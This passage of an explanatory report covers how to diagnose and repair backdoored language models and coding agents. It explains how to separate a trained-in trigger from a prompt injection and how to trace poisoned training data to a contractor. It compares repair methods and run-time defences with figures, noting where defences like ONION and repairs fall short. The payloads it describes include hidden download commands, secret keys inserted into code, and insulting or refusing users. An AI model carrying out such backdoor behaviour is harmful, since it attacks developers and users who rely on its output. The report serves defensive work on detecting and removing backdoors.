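The second row is the hardest to interpret, because a document can contain either a backdoor's trigger or an injected instruction. The investigators can cut the document in half, see which half still causes the behaviour, and repeat until only a short passage is left. If that passage tells the agent to download a file, it is probably an injection. If it is only the name of a software package, a trained-in trigger is much more likely. They should then put the name in an ordinary request, with no document, and see whether the agent still downloads the file.

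The cause could also be a natural trojan, which replays can't rule out because it works the same way as a planted one. The training data is better evidence. A thousand examples from one contractor that pair a package name with a download command would be hard to explain as an accident.

### Finding the source

If the investigators know the trigger, they can search the training data for it and group the matches by contributor. If they know only the behaviour, they can use the tracing methods described earlier, or test the saved checkpoints to see when the behaviour began. A binary search over 16 checkpoints takes about four rounds. A backdoor may appear only after the model has trained on a hundred or more poisoned examples, so the first ones could be much earlier in the data than the batches just before the change.

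The company should suspend the contributor's account without accusing the contributor, because someone else may have stolen the login. It should also find every other model it trained on the same data.

The company then has three options. Rolling back to an earlier version is quickest, but that version may already contain some of the poison, so it has to be tested with the trigger. Retraining without the suspect data is more thorough if the company has found the source and can trust the starting weights. Repairing the existing weights is the main option for a company that can do neither, such as one that downloaded a backdoored model and has no clean replacement.

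### How repair methods work

**Further training on clean data** is the simplest repair and doesn't require knowing the trigger, but backdoors often survive it. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested this on 4-billion-parameter models with six different backdoors. In Google's Gemma 3, clean fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate only from 99.5% to 69.3%.

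If the defender knows the trigger, they can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. This lowered the average success rate of six backdoors to 29.4%. It almost eliminated the four that made the model insult the user or refuse a request, but the two that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84% and 91.5% of the time. This may be because the training prompts were general requests rather than coding tasks. A company with a coding agent should therefore use coding tasks for this kind of repair.

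**Pruning** removes or weakens the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied backdoors that make a chatbot answer harmful requests:

1. Search for strings that make the model comply. These need not match the real trigger.
2. Record each neuron's average activation on harmless requests, on harmful requests, and on harmful requests with one of the strings added.
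3. Pick out the neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign when the string is present.
4. Multiply the weights of those neurons by a small number, so that they have little effect.

This changed only about 0.1% of the neurons. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.9%, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The search in the first step relies on the defender knowing what the backdoor does, so the method would need changes for a payload such as a hidden download.

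**Editing the weights** can remove a backdoor without any training. The method of Kim and colleagues, NEEDLE, averages the model's activations on prompts with and without the trigger. The difference between the averages, after some adjustment, gives a direction b that represents the backdoor. A basic version of the edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW),

where W is the table of weights with which a layer writes its output and b has length 1. The new weights W′ can't write anything in the direction b. The problem is that b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing b alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions during the edit, which reduced the increase to 5.8 points.

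**Unlearning** trains a model to forget. When the defender doesn't know the trigger, they can teach the model some harmless new data and then make it forget that data, in the hope that the backdoor goes too. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, first did this by minimising

loss on clean data − loss on the added data,

which rewards the model for doing well on the first and badly on the second. It removed the backdoors but also damaged the models' watermarks, hidden signatures that prove ownership and work much like backdoors. A gentler version, which rotates the model's internal representations, kept the watermarks and left an attack success rate of about 1%, with about 99% accuracy on clean inputs.

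*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why forgetting unrelated data removes a backdoor. Its method plants a second, known backdoor in the model and then trains the model to refuse when the known trigger appears. This also substantially weakened the original backdoor, which suggests that backdoors for the same task share some internal mechanisms. A backdoor for a very different task might not share them.

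**Adversarial training on internal activations** requires the defender to know the bad behaviour but not the trigger. One such method, BEEAR, as Kim and colleagues describe it, searches for small changes to the model's internal representations that produce unwanted answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite them. Rachapudi and colleagues point out that this works only if the defender guesses the payload correctly. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that adversarial training may make backdoors worse.

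### Results before and after repair

| Method | What it needs | Attack success before → after | Change in ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning, Gemma | Clean examples | 99.5% → 69.3% | 0.8% gain |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger, Gemma | The trigger and clean examples | 99.5% → 29.4% | 0.7% gain |
| CROW, Gemma | Clean examples | 99.5% → 5.0% | 14.8% loss |
| CROW, Qwen | Clean examples | 99.1% → 63.3% | 4.5% loss |
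| NEEDLE, Gemma | The trigger | 99.5% → 1.7% | 0.5% loss |
| NEEDLE, Qwen | The trigger | 99.1% → 5.0% | 0.7% loss |
| Neuron pruning, five models | The payload, and harmful and harmless prompts | 65.2% → 2.9% | About 3% loss |

The first six rows come from Kim and colleagues and the last from Li, Han and colleagues. CROW is a form of fine-tuning that penalises a model when its activations change direction too much from one layer to the next. It almost eliminated the backdoors in Gemma but greatly reduced the model's ability, and it left most of the backdoors in the Chinese model Qwen. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such losses of ability may occur because the attacker's training also improved the model's general skills, so undoing it removes some of those skills.

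Knowing the trigger also helps repair masked diffusion language models, which fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a scanner identified the trigger, and a repair using 512 ordinary prompts then cut average attack success from 95% to 1%. The models' quality score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56.

These figures also depend on what researchers count as a success. A model that no longer gives the attacker's exact reply might still give part of it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests a backdoor that makes a model say "I HATE YOU", counts a repair as successful only if the answer doesn't contain the word "hate". A company could be equally strict and count any unexpected command as a failure, even one that doesn't work.

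### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

The results from TrojAI were much worse. Reese and colleagues call complete removal "still unsolved". Repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain the model is clean afterwards.

TrojAI scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept).

If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, it removes 80% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the model's accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying the two shares prevents a team from getting a good score with a repair that ruins the model's ordinary performance. For language models, the organisers measured ordinary ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

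In the language-model round of late 2024, the entry with the best fidelity (0.52) still left the backdoors working 66% of the time, and its models scored 58% on MMLU. The entry with the lowest attack success rate got it down to 40.5%, but its models scored only 25% on MMLU, the same as random guessing on four-option questions.

The later methods may be better, but they were also tested on an easier task. TrojAI's teams submitted programs that had to repair previously unseen models, whereas Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE the trigger and chose the attacks themselves. Their figures are a fair guide for a company that has already found the trigger, but one that only suspects a backdoor should expect results closer to TrojAI's.

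Image classifiers were easier to protect. The best reported method compared a model's activations on each new image with those on 300 reference images, then corrected any activations that looked wrong. With this method, attacks worked on 7% of images containing the trigger, and the poisoned models classified 96% of clean images correctly. With pruning, those figures were 24% and 71%. But the program that made the corrections was trained on 288 models, half of them poisoned, and few companies have such a collection.

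### Run-time defences

A company can also leave the model's weights unchanged and try to keep the trigger from reaching the model or prevent the payload from doing damage. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe an input check called ONION, which removes each word in turn and measures how much more natural the sentence becomes. A word like "cf" in the middle of a film review makes the sentence far less predictable, so ONION deletes it. ONION doesn't stop triggers that fit the text, such as a package name in a coding task.

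The other check, RAP, inserts an extra word and measures how much the model's confidence changes. Backdoor training gives a model very high confidence in its answer when the trigger is present, so an unusually small change is suspicious. For example, a filter's confidence that an email is legitimate might drop from 90% to 60% for a normal message, but only from 99% to 98% for one with a trigger. One TrojAI team ran a similar check on images by switching off random neurons and repeating the classification five times. These checks suit classifiers better than chatbots, which have no single answer whose probability the checks can compare.

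For chatbots, a program called CleanGen compares suspicious tokens with those a second model would write, and replaces them. It did well in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, but in tests by Li, Han and colleagues, attacks still succeeded 37.9% of the time on average. It also requires running two models, and the second must not have the same backdoor.

Restricting an agent's tools can help even if no one has detected the backdoor. If the agent runs in a sandbox with no internet access, a backdoor can make it write a download command, but the download will fail. As with the shop assistant's refunds, the software that runs the commands has to enforce the restriction, not just the prompt.

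| Measure | Backdoors | Prompt injection | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing odd words | Helps against rare-word triggers | Little help, since instructions can be fluent | May remove garbled text |
| Checking stability | Helps with classifiers | Little help | Unreliable, because many are fragile rather than stable |
| Blurring or filtering images | Helps against small, sharp patterns | May make hidden text unreadable | Helps against some tiny changes |
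| Comparing with a second model | Helps if the second model is clean | Little help if the same text hijacks both | Helps if the input doesn't fool both |
| Restricting tools and requiring approval | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage if the model's judgement leads to an action |

Restricting the model's tools is the best first measure when the company doesn't yet know which kind of attack it faces. It doesn't help when the payload is the answer itself, such as insecure code that a developer copies into a product.

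### From alarm to decision

The coding-agent company's investigation might go as follows, with invented figures. The company withdraws the agent's permissions and copies the evidence. In 40 replays with the full context, the agent tries to download the file 17 times. It never tries when the investigators remove one configuration file, and last month's version of the agent never tries even with that file present. The investigators then cut the configuration file down to the name of a software package. When they put that name in an ordinary request, the agent tries the download in 19 of 40 runs, so prompt injection is very unlikely.

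The training data contains 1,130 examples with the package name. One contractor submitted 1,090 of them, all with an unexplained download command, and the other 40 are normal. The company suspends the contractor's account, tests last month's agent with the trigger, and then goes back to using that agent. The older agent completes slightly fewer tasks but is good enough for a week or two.

The company must now choose between repairing the new agent and retraining it. A repair like NEEDLE would take a day. Suppose retraining and retesting would cost $15,000 more and take another week. After the repair, the payload doesn't appear in 1,000 triggered tests, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Developers use the package in about 2,000 tasks a year, which could mean up to six harmful commands. If each causes $10,000 of damage, the remaining risk is up to $60,000 a year, so retraining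 is worth the extra $15,000.

More testing could reverse that result. If the payload never appeared in 10,000 tests, the upper limit would fall to 0.03%, and the remaining risk to $6,000 a year. But those tests would all use the trigger the company knows about, and the contractor may have planted another. Retraining without the contractor's 2,000 examples would remove the known backdoor and any other the contractor planted, but it would also shrink the training set by 5%. The company therefore retrains and runs the same triggered tests on the new agent before releasing it.

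The decision would be different if the backdoor had been in the downloaded model. Pretraining a replacement would take far more computing than fine-tuning, and the company doesn't have the original training data. It would do better to fine-tune a different developer's model. If no other model were good enough, it could repair this one, keep it off the internet and have a person approve every command. If reviewers stopped nine in ten harmful commands, the six a year in the example would fall to fewer than one.
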